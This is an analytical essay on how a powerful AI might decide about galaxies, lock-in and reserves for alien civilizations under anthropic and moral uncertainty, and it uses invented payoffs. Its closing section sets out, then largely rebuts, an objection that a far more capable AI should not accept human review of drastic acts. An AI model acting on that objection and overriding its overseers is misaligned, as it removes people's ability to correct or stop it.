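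In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill uses a definition from Finnveden and two co-authors, in which a feature of the world is *locked in* once the range of ways it might turn out in the long run has become much narrower. A world government that wanted to keep its constitution forever could train an AI to enforce it, put that AI in charge of the police and the army, and store copies in many places. It could also periodically reload the original to check whether later versions had drifted. Leaders' deaths, rebellions and new inventions have all upset past regimes, and advanced technology could remove all three threats. MacAskill expects this century to settle about a third of the present variance in how good the future will be, mostly through events other than extinction or an AI takeover.

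If there are other civilizations, a bad lock-in on Earth harms a smaller part of the universe, because they follow their own values elsewhere. But it does just as much harm in the galaxies we hold, and it also prevents us from adapting to the others. An AI whose goals couldn't be revised would be unable to accept a fair settlement that its designers hadn't foreseen, or to act on a moral argument it first heard from another civilization. An AI that expects other civilizations to exist therefore has an extra reason to keep its values open to change.

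Using up resources is similar. Others would still have their own stars, so burning ours would waste a smaller share of all resources. But energy is useful for almost any purpose, so even neighbours with no interest in our art or ethics might have wanted it. If an AI later concluded that they would do more good with a galaxy than it could, it could hand the galaxy over only if it hadn't already burnt it out. Bostrom suggests preserving the option to use resources until we hear from a cosmic host or come closer to knowing as much as it does. He adds that the host's norms might still require something of us now.

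An AI could use a few star systems near home and leave the rest alone. Fisher and Krutilla (1983), in *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation*, show that, under certain assumptions, the best fraction of an area to preserve is larger when people expect to learn more about it.

Extinction is Fisher and Krutilla's main example of an irreversible loss. Botanists had recently found a perennial wild relative of corn in a remote part of Mexico where developers were about to build. Farmers have to replant ordinary corn every year, so a successful hybrid might save American farmers about $4 billion a year, by a calculation that Fisher and Krutilla call highly conjectural. If the developers had arrived first, the plant would have been lost without anyone knowing its value.

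People have destroyed cultures in the same way. The Forethought essay mentions the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. A crusade between 1209 and 1229 killed about 200,000 people, and by 1350 the sect had disappeared from Europe. The main objection is the harm to the victims, but the destruction also means that nobody can learn what the Cathars might have gone on to think.

Other civilizations do little to reduce such a loss. MacAskill estimates a chance of around 50% that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe if all life on Earth ended. They would bring their own species and languages, but ours would still be gone.

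If other civilizations exist, destroying a species or a language could easily be a larger loss, because any number of them can learn from the same genome or language, whereas only one can burn a given star. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a species is worth 1 to us as a source of knowledge, and a hundredth as much to each of 1,000 civilizations that might one day receive what we learned. Destroying it then loses 1 if we are alone and 11 if those civilizations exist. An AI could copy the genome first, but anything nobody had thought to record would still be lost.

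The same reasoning applies if a probe finds a planet whose only life is microbes. The microbes could come from a second origin of life and be what scientists would most like to study, even though the planet's raw materials might seem far more valuable.

### The long reflection

Ord and MacAskill have proposed waiting on a much larger scale. In his book *The Precipice*, which *What is existential security* quotes, Ord recommends that humanity proceed in three phases. It should first reach *existential security*, in which the risk of extinction or permanent collapse is low and stays low. It should then use a *long reflection* to work out what kind of future would be best, and only afterwards try to achieve that future. *For A Deep Reflection* quotes Ord's description of the second phase as a time to "reflect upon what we truly desire". MacAskill has suggested that this phase might last tens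 of thousands of years.

Security has to come first because risk accumulates. At a steady risk of 1% per century, humanity would have a 37% chance of surviving 10,000 years of reflection. If expanding at once would avoid that risk, then in the example above waiting would be worth at most 3.7, compared with 5 for committing now, even if the AI was certain to learn the answer. Ord calculates that if the risk instead started at 1% and fell by a tenth each century, the chance of never suffering such a catastrophe would be about 90%.

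People might not learn much, even from a very long wait. MacAskill notes that moral progress may depend on new generations replacing old ones. If people stop dying, or design their successors to share their own values, 10,000 years of debate could change very few minds.

Who does the reflecting also matters. MacAskill has said that it would be reckless to tell an AI to work out what is right and then do it, because that would close off other options. He would prefer AIs to supply arguments while people make the judgements, at least at first. He now treats the long reflection as one version of what Forethought calls "viatopia", a state from which society could reach an excellent future without yet knowing what that future looks like.

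### What can go wrong during a pause

Somebody has to enforce a pause, and whoever does might never give up the power. MacAskill calls one way this could happen "lock-in escape velocity". A government that is secure for ten years uses that time to secure itself for the next 20, then uses those 20 years to secure the next 40. Suppose it has a 10% chance of losing power in the first period, and that this chance halves in each later one. It then has an 81% chance of ruling forever. Ord's calculation for a civilization whose risk of catastrophe keeps falling uses the same arithmetic.

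People might not notice in time that permanent stagnation is coming. Bostrom compares it to a supertanker slowing to a halt. The ship's fate may have been decided much earlier, when the engine failed or pirates boarded unseen. He therefore thinks the yearly risk of permanent stagnation may already be higher than it looks.

The risk of capture during a pause can easily outweigh the loss of galaxies from waiting. Suppose a pause carries a 1% chance that someone takes control and makes the region worthless. To justify waiting, the AI then needs slightly more than a 1% chance of learning the answer. That is about 10,000 times the chance it needed when the only loss from waiting was a millionth of the galaxies.

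One safeguard is to give every major rule an expiry date. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) gives the example of Intelsat, an international satellite network that began under interim agreements. Negotiations for permanent agreements started after five years and took another four. Starting with temporary agreements helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. For a society of fast-thinking AIs, a law could expire after a certain amount of computation instead of a number of years. But if the rule is a pause on launches, anyone who dislikes it will know from the expiry date when to be ready to launch.

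Rivals on Earth may not wait. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk warns that a race to launch probes would disadvantage people who want more time to reflect. How much this matters depends on what the rivals would do with the space. If the AI has a 10% chance of learning the answer and loses almost nothing by the delay itself, waiting is worth 5.5, compared with 5 for guessing now. If a rival would make the region worthless, waiting is a mistake when the chance of losing the region is above about 9%. But if the rival would use it as well as the AI could by guessing, the region would still be worth 5, and an AI that cares about the total good has no reason to race.

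Inaction can also have irreversible effects. The OECD notes that delaying climate policy avoids unrecoverable spending but allows warming that may be permanent. In space, someone could claim the resources before there are any rules. The Sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches Earth, so a country or company that captured much of it could outgrow everyone else without fighting. Anyone who wants to leave the use of other galaxies undecided may therefore have to act early. MacAskill suggests that new space laws could require international agreement for travel beyond the solar system, a clause that might meet little resistance while such travel still seems remote.

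### When there is nothing to learn

Fisher stresses that postponing a decision has value only because the decision maker expects to learn something by waiting. If *r* is zero, any loss from waiting makes it a mistake. The AI is in this position if it hopes to observe agents so far away that no signal from them can ever reach it. Better physics or philosophy might change its confidence that such agents exist, but it would never see what they chose.

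Waiting to watch for neighbours is only slightly more promising. On the earlier figures, even in a crowded universe, the chance that a new civilization comes into view within a century is smaller than the share of our space we would lose by waiting that long. Research is a better reason to wait. Within a century, chemists might show how easily life starts, and astronomers might learn whether planets around small stars keep their atmospheres.

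### When knowledge gets in the way of cooperation

Learning can also do harm, because an agent that follows norms only out of prudence may stop following them once it knows its own position. Bostrom compares the agent's earlier uncertainty to a "veil of ignorance", behind which people have selfish reasons to choose fair rules because they don't know their own position.

Suppose two civilizations are about to meet and neither knows which is stronger. If they fight over 100 galaxies, the war destroys 20, the stronger side gets the other 80, and the weaker gets nothing. They could instead agree now that the stronger will take 60 and the weaker 40. While each thinks it has an even chance of being the stronger, it expects 50 galaxies from the agreement and 40 from a war, so both should agree. Once they have measured each other's strength, the stronger side would rather fight for 80 than accept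 60.

This is consistent with Fisher's result that option value is never negative, which concerns a single decision maker whose options stay the same. Here the new knowledge removes an option, because the stronger side will no longer agree.

An AI could avoid the problem by committing itself to the agreement before it learned its position, although a rushed commitment might lock in a mistake. An updateless AI wouldn't need to commit, because it would keep to the policy that looked best before it learned its position. An AI that cared about the weaker side for its own sake wouldn't need to either. Designers can therefore leave open what an AI will do with its galaxies, but they have good reason to settle how it will treat weaker agents before it learns how strong it is.

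## Choosing one policy while the uncertainty lasts

An AI can keep many options open, but it still has to follow some policy while nobody knows whether other civilizations exist. Much of that policy doesn't depend on whether they do. The table lists the main choices, and its last two columns show what changes if unreachable others or simulators exist and the reachable universe is otherwise empty. "Same" means the best option is the one for empty reach.

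| Choice | Empty reach | Shared reach | Unreachable others | Simulators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard against destroying itself by accident | Yes | Same | Same | Same |
| Spend a century preparing before launch | Yes, if it improves the plan even slightly | Same | Same | Same |
| Make its own values permanent | No | Same | Same | Same |
| Run a program that aliens have sent | No | Same | Same | Same |
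| Protect humans and other weaker beings | Yes | Same | Same | Same |
| Act on guesses about what more powerful beings want | No | Same | Same | Same |
| Put extra effort into survival or good values | Survival, in the earlier example | Good values | Same | Same |
| Set galaxies aside for latecomers | No | Yes | Same | Same |
| Do favours for aliens' values | No | Yes, in trade | Only large favours that take few resources, and only if the case for ECL holds | Same |

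Six of the nine rows never change, so people who disagree completely about aliens can still agree on most of what an AI should do. The possibility of simulators doesn't change the policies, because an AI has so little evidence about what simulators would reward. An average utilitarian would need one more row, since civilizations she can't reach could affect whether she should create new happy lives.

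### A reserve that waits for contact

The choice about latecomers shows how an AI can act well without settling the question. Suppose it has three possible policies. It can expand and use every galaxy it reaches. It can permanently reserve some galaxies for whoever arrives. Or it can leave those same galaxies unused, hand them over if somebody arrives, and use them itself if nobody has arrived by some very late date.

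These payoffs are invented. They are much lower in shared reach because the AI gets only a small part of the space. Holding the reserve loses 1 in empty reach because some galaxies stand idle for a long time. In shared reach it does slightly worse than a firm commitment because neighbours place less trust in a promise the AI could still withdraw.

| Policy | Empty reach | Shared reach | Expected value at 85% on empty reach | Expected value at 1% on empty reach |
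|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expand with no reserve | 100 | 4 | 85.6 | 5.0 |
| Commit a reserve now | 90 | 6 | 77.4 | 6.8 |
| Hold a reserve until contact | 99 | 5.8 | 85.0 | 6.7 |

The 85% is close to what the self-sampling assumption (SSA) gave in Cook's model. The 1% is generous for the self-indication assumption (SIA), which gave less than 0.1%.

If *p* is the probability of empty reach, the first two policies are equally good when

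100*p* + 4(1 − *p*) = 90*p* + 6(1 − *p*),

which gives *p* = 1/6. Above that, expanding with no reserve is better than committing one now. Below it, committing is better. An AI that considered only these two policies would have to decide which side of one in six it was on, and the anthropic rules disagree about that.

The third policy makes the disagreement much less important. When *p* is one in six, it is worth 21.3 and each of the others is worth 20. It is the best of the three when *p* is between about 2% and 64%, and nearly as good as the best outside that range.

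We can also compare the policies by their *regret*, which is how much less a policy achieves than the best policy would have in the same case. Expanding with no reserve has a regret of 0 in empty reach and 2 in shared reach. Committing now has a regret of 10 in empty reach and 0 in shared reach. Holding until contact has regrets of 1 and 0.2, so its worst regret is lower than that of either other policy. It also does best if we measure regret as a share of the best result, since it loses at most about 3%, compared with 33% for expanding with no reserve and 10% for committing now.

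This assumes that holding the reserve loses little value. If it lost 5 in empty reach instead of 1, the third policy would be best only when *p* was between about 4% and 26%, and expanding with no reserve would have the smallest maximum regret. A designer should find out how much value is lost by leaving galaxies idle before relying on this policy. The AI must also keep its promise when the neighbours arrive, even if it turns out to be the stronger side.

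A reserve of this kind can't help civilizations beyond the AI's reach. The AI will never make contact with them, so promising to help them on contact amounts to never helping. It could instead start doing them favours once physicists were confident that space was vast and philosophers had a better account of linked choices. But since it would never see a favour returned, it should do only favours that take few resources.

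### When the anthropic rule is in doubt

The gap between 1% and 85% comes mostly from the choice of anthropic rule, and researchers are still proposing new ones. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (Brewer, Lewis and Goodman, 2026) recommends a rule called full indexical conditioning. You multiply the probability that somebody with exactly your memories exists by the probability that, of all the observers who exist, you are that one.

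Suppose each observer has a tiny chance *ε* of having exactly your memories. If there are *N* observers, the first probability is about *Nε* and the second is 1/*N*. Their product is *ε*, however large *N* is, so your existence is no evidence that the universe is crowded. In the earlier star example, this rule would leave the two hypotheses that the silence didn't rule out equally likely, as SSA did.

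Your circumstances can still be evidence about proportions. Brewer and colleagues imagine that Alice knows she was born in Wales but has no idea how many people live in any country. If she starts out thinking that every possible Welsh share of the combined population of Wales and the United States is equally likely, her birth there should raise her probability that Wales has more people from 1/2 to 3/4. They also argue that the choice of reference class stops mattering once the class is large enough. That would remove one of the main objections to SSA, but their arguments so far are only informal.

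One way to act under several rules is to average the probabilities they give, weighted by how much you trust each rule. An AI that trusted SSA and SIA equally would assign a 43% chance that its reach is empty. Holding a reserve until contact would then be worth 45.9, compared with 45.3 for expanding with no reserve and 42.1 for committing a reserve now. Holding a reserve until contact would remain the best policy as long as the AI's confidence in SSA was between about 1.4% and 75%.

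The main alternative to averaging is to follow whichever rule you trust most. That would work poorly in this example, because an AI would expand with no reserve if it were 51% confident in SSA, but commit a reserve now if it were 49% confident. Either way, it would not choose the policy that does well under both rules.

In *The Evidentialist's Wager*, MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues defend this kind of hedging between decision theories. They imagine that several lives depend on your choice, and that causal and evidential decision theory recommend different options. For $5, you can read a book from the year 10,000 that proves which theory is right. If you ought simply to do what the correct theory recommends, you shouldn't buy the book, because under either theory it's better to follow that theory's advice at once than to pay $5 first. Yet it would be reckless not to buy it. So there seems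 to be a sense of "ought" that takes your uncertainty into account.

Hedging between theories leads to a regress, because someone unsure which theory is right may also be unsure how to hedge, and then how to choose between ways of hedging. MacAskill and colleagues accept that this is a major challenge and assume it has some solution.

Averaging is easiest when the theories differ only about probabilities. SSA and SIA can assign different probabilities to the same outcomes without differing on how good those outcomes are. Total and average utilitarianism do differ on how good outcomes are, so an AI unsure between them also needs an exchange rate between value under one theory and value under the other. Suppose it decides that an extra unit of welfare counts equally under both theories when only one person exists. Giving one unit to each of a billion people is then worth a billion under total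 utilitarianism and 1 under average utilitarianism. Even a small credence in the total view would settle nearly every choice, although neither theory requires that exchange rate.

### Letting the largest world decide

You could also act as though you were in the world where your choice makes the most difference. Cook prefers this approach in the Center on Long-Term Risk report. He considers three places where copies of you might be: civilizations that will later expand, civilizations that never will, and short-lived simulations. He bases the whole decision on the first group because an expanding civilization controls far more resources. He notes that this would be a mistake if the effects of present choices faded before the expansion began.

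Like Riché, MacAskill and colleagues think altruists who are unsure about decision theory should usually follow evidential theory, and they support this view with similar reasoning. Their example is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the closed box may hold ten doses of a cure for a fatal disease and the other box holds one. Taking both boxes saves one extra life on the causal calculation, while taking only the closed box saves about nine more on the evidential calculation.

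If 1,000 agents like you face the same choice, the evidential stakes rise to about 9,000 lives, while the causal stakes remain one life. Evidential theory should then guide the choice if you give it more than about a one in 9,000 chance of being right. With 10^20 such agents, a chance of about one in 10^21 would be enough.

If an AI chooses by expected value, a very improbable theory can determine its choices. Suppose an AI is almost certain that its choice affects only its own region, where the better option gains 100. It gives one chance in a trillion to a theory of physics that links its choice to those of 10^20 other civilizations, each of which would gain 1 if it chose the other option. That theory adds 100 million to the other option's expected gain, so the AI chooses that option even though it is almost certain that it is the worse one.

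An even less probable theory might involve still more civilizations. If each tenfold increase in the number of civilizations only halves the probability, the expected stakes rise fivefold each time. There is then always a larger world with higher expected stakes, so the AI's choice depends on where it happens to stop looking.

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show that avoiding this is harder than it looks. In their example, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%, then for one that gives 100 years with a probability 0.1% lower, and so on. Each swap looks sensible. After 50,000 swaps, the ticket is for 10^50,000 years, but the chance that it works is less than one in 10^21.

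A theory that recommends trading certain gains for tiny chances of enormous ones is *reckless*. A theory that at some point refuses a tiny extra risk, no matter how large the gain, is *timid*. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory is one or the other, unless it allows A to be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C.

An AI that hedges between theories can become reckless because of a theory it thinks is very unlikely. Suppose it gives 99.9% of its credence to a theory in which value has an upper limit and 0.1% to one in which it has none. If it adds up the two theories' values, weighted by credence, the total has no upper limit either, so a large enough prize can justify any gamble. Beckstead and Thomas illustrate where this might lead with a future civilization that could either build a superb but finite utopia or search for a way to produce infinite value.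 A reckless civilization would keep searching even as it grew more confident that the search would fail, because it would never be certain.

Putting an upper limit on value avoids this problem but has an odd consequence. If extra good matters less once the universe already contains a lot of it, then whether an AI should take a risk in its own galaxies could depend on how many happy lives exist in galaxies it can never see.

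Ignoring probabilities below some threshold, such as one in a million, is simpler. But an AI could then ignore a large risk by accident. If it described a 10% risk in enough detail, it could split it into a million risks of one in ten million each, all below the threshold. The threshold would have to apply to a broad kind of possibility, and somebody would have to decide what counted as one kind. That rule is awkward, but a designer would probably find it easier to accept than an AI that would bet every galaxy on a one in a trillion chance.

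### Limiting regret and dividing resources

An AI that chose the policy with the smallest maximum regret would not need a probability for empty reach, which is attractive when the rules disagree so much. But its choice could depend on options it would never take. Suppose we add a fourth policy to the example, in which the AI gives all its galaxies to a joint project with its neighbours. This achieves 30 in shared reach and nothing in empty reach. The maximum regrets become 26 for no reserve, 24 for committing a reserve now, 24.2 for holding one until contact, and 100 for the joint project. Adding the joint project makes the AI commit a reserve at once, even though it rejects the project itself.

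A related rule, *robust satisficing*, is to look for an option that does well enough across a wide range of possibilities. Mogensen and Thorstad examine it as a norm for decisions under deep uncertainty. If "well enough" means at least 95% of the best of the original three results in each case, only holding the reserve until contact qualifies. If the comparison were instead with the best option on the list, adding the joint project would change this result too. A fixed standard, such as at least 95 in empty reach and 5 in shared reach, would avoid the problem, but someone has to choose it.

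An AI that was uncertain about ethics could divide its resources among moral theories. *Wheeling and dealing* (Plant 2022) describes an approach in which each theory has an imaginary representative, who receives resources in proportion to your credence in the theory and can then bargain with the others. If an AI with 20 billion galaxies was 60% confident in average utilitarianism and 40% confident in total utilitarianism, their representatives would start with 12 billion and 8 billion galaxies. The total utilitarian might ask for the galaxies nearest to likely neighbours, where a reserve would be most useful, and offer more galaxies elsewhere in return.

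This limits the influence of improbable theories. A theory with a credence of one in a trillion would get a fiftieth of a galaxy, no matter how much was at stake under it. Plant notes that Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt, who formalized the approach, tentatively judged it worse than maximizing expected value across moral theories.

Dividing resources can also waste them. If an AI used half its galaxies with no reserve and half with a committed reserve, and payoffs scaled in proportion, it would get 95 in empty reach and 5 in shared reach. Holding a reserve until contact is better in both cases, giving 99 and 5.8. Some choices can't be divided, such as whether to make the AI's values permanent. The representatives could still bargain over those, but one with a very small share would have little influence.

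For the reserve, averaging over the rules and limiting regret both favour waiting for contact. That agreement matters more than the exact expected values, which come from invented payoffs. When the methods give different answers, an AI should be especially wary of a choice that is better only in the largest and least likely worlds.

### Whether any number is justified

Averaging requires a probability for empty reach, but perhaps nobody can justify one. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, argues that we have no impartial reason to prefer any action to any other. He bases this on *unawareness*, meaning that we can picture many possible consequences only vaguely and that nobody has thought of some others.

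His argument has three premises. First, to prefer one action on impartial grounds, you need a reason to think that an idealized version of yourself, who could add up every consequence across the cosmos, would judge it better. Second, if your understanding of the consequences is too coarse, you have no such reason. Third, our understanding is that coarse. One sign is that people trying to do the most good have repeatedly discovered considerations that made a helpful act look harmful. The earlier safeguard shows how this can happen, since it saved lives but made a misaligned AI more likely to expand.

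DiGiovanni's earlier post, *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (2025), develops a version of expected value that allows for unawareness. A strategy's expected value is a range instead of a single number, because there are many reasonable ways to fill in the missing details. One strategy is better than another only if it has a higher expected value under all of them.

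By that standard, even holding the reserve until contact isn't better than the other policies. If every probability from 1% to 85% is reasonable, expanding with no reserve does best at the top of the range and committing a reserve does best at the bottom. If astronomers narrowed the range to 5% to 60%, holding the reserve until contact would beat both throughout. But that would settle the choice only if the payoffs covered everything important, and DiGiovanni doubts that they do.

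*I can’t conveniently assume good and bad unknown unknowns ‘cancel out’* includes the view that we can't say how likely aliens are to use our part of space better than we would. Assigning a 50% chance would let us calculate the expected value of preventing extinction, but the calculation has no definite answer if the probability has no definite value.

Soares objects that we have to choose something, and that even delay is a choice. DiGiovanni answers that being forced to choose doesn't give us an impartial reason to prefer one option over another. MacAskill has suggested that unforeseen harms and benefits cancel out, since we don't know whether their overall effect is good or bad. DiGiovanni replies that not knowing this doesn't show that they balance exactly, and that any newly discovered consequence would upset the balance. Robi Rahman, a commenter, thought this was good news because a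 new discovery should tell us which way to correct our estimates. DiGiovanni answers that the evidence points in several directions and we don't know how to combine it.

Another objection is that we aren't clueless about everyday decisions, even though they also have unforeseen consequences. DiGiovanni thinks this is because in everyday life we understand how things work, or have often succeeded in similar situations. Nobody has that understanding or experience with civilizations spreading between galaxies. Some critics are more confident that some acts make the world better than that all of his premises are true.

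The case against assigning a precise probability to empty reach is strong. The figures of 1% and 85% differ because of a disagreement about how to reason, and there may be no fact that would justify an AI in settling on 43%. The further conclusion, that no act is impartially better than any other, is much harder to accept. It would mean that a careful policy that loses little in every known case is no better than a reckless one, because of consequences nobody can describe.

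DiGiovanni holds that honesty and compassion can still guide someone who has no idea what the total consequences of an act will be, so this uncertainty doesn't mean that nothing matters. Designers should build on this by making an AI's commitments to the people around it independent of calculations about the cosmos. If an AI refuses to deceive or harm people only because of such a calculation, a new consideration about aliens could reverse the refusal.

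### Checks for a designer or reviewer

Before an AI acts on beliefs about other civilizations, it should state which belief each action depends on and what evidence would change it. A reviewer could ask for something like this:

| Proposed action | What it depends on | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Hold galaxies in reserve until contact | At least a 36% chance of shared reach, with the payoffs above | Strong evidence that life almost never starts, or a higher loss from leaving galaxies idle |
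| Move effort from survival to good values | Others would fill much of the space and do some good there | Evidence that no other civilization will come, or that others would do harm |
| Do a favour for unreachable others | A very large universe and sufficiently linked choices | Evidence that choices are linked mainly between agents with the same values |
| Launch before the preparations are finished | A rival from Earth is about to leave | An agreement that both sides can check |

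Holding the reserve is better than having none if the chance of shared reach is above 36%. If the AI can't give a threshold like this, the reviewer can't tell whether new evidence should matter. If no observation would change the AI's mind, the action depends on argument alone and deserves more suspicion.

The reviewer should then repeat the calculation with a different anthropic rule, and again without the least likely hypothesis. The second check shows whether the recommendation depends on a very unlikely possibility, such as one with a one in a billion chance of being true.

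Suppose an AI proposes to give half its galaxies permanently to the values of unreachable others. It estimates an 80% chance that the universe is large enough, a 50% chance that the right decision theory supports cooperation, a 30% chance that its choices are linked closely enough to those of agents with other values, and a 50% chance that it has worked out what they want. If each estimate assumes that the earlier claims are true, there is a 6% chance that all four are true. If any of them is false, the gift would be pointless, and the AI would never find out.

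The AI could answer that 6% is enough, given how many agents would benefit. If the stakes were large enough, it could say the same of 0.006%. So the limit on drastic acts has to be a rule that no expected value can override. If an act is hard to reverse and depends on one long chain of speculation, the AI doesn't carry it out. Several arguments for the same act are better than one only if they could fail separately. Five arguments that assume evidential decision theory all fail if that theory is wrong.

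The AI can report the proposal and leave the decision to people, as with its conclusions about a cosmic host. In the meantime, it can take reversible steps, such as leaving some galaxies unused. People must be able to change the policy later, even if the AI finds their reasons unconvincing.

### Should a far more capable AI accept these limits?

One objection is that an AI much wiser than its overseers would mostly lose by listening to them. Suppose 95% of the drastic acts it proposes are right. A right act gains 1 and a wrong one loses *L*. Human reviewers block 60% of the wrong acts, but also 20% of the right ones. The average result is 0.95 − 0.05*L* without review and 0.76 − 0.02*L* with it, so review helps only when *L* is more than about 6. Review appears less worthwhile as the AI becomes more reliable. If the AI is right 99.9% of the time, review helps only when *L* is more than 333.

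This calculation assumes that a blocked act never happens. Usually it would only be delayed, and if the neighbours are a billion light-years away, a century's delay loses about one part in 8 million of the space. If people eventually approve the right proposals, review is worthwhile even for the AI that is right 99.9% of the time, and even if its mistakes are quite small.

Nobody could check the 99.9% figure, also because nobody ever learns how choices about agents in other universes turn out. Great ability in mathematics or engineering is some evidence that an AI reasons well about such agents, but it might also make the AI better at persuading people of something false.

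The objection has some force. If people refused every proposal forever, a wise and good AI would achieve less than it could have, perhaps far less. It might also face an emergency that left no time to ask. Designers can allow for emergencies by letting the AI take defensive steps that people can undo. They can also relax the limits as they find better ways to check its reasoning. If they start with no limits and later find that the AI was wrong, they may be unable to impose any.
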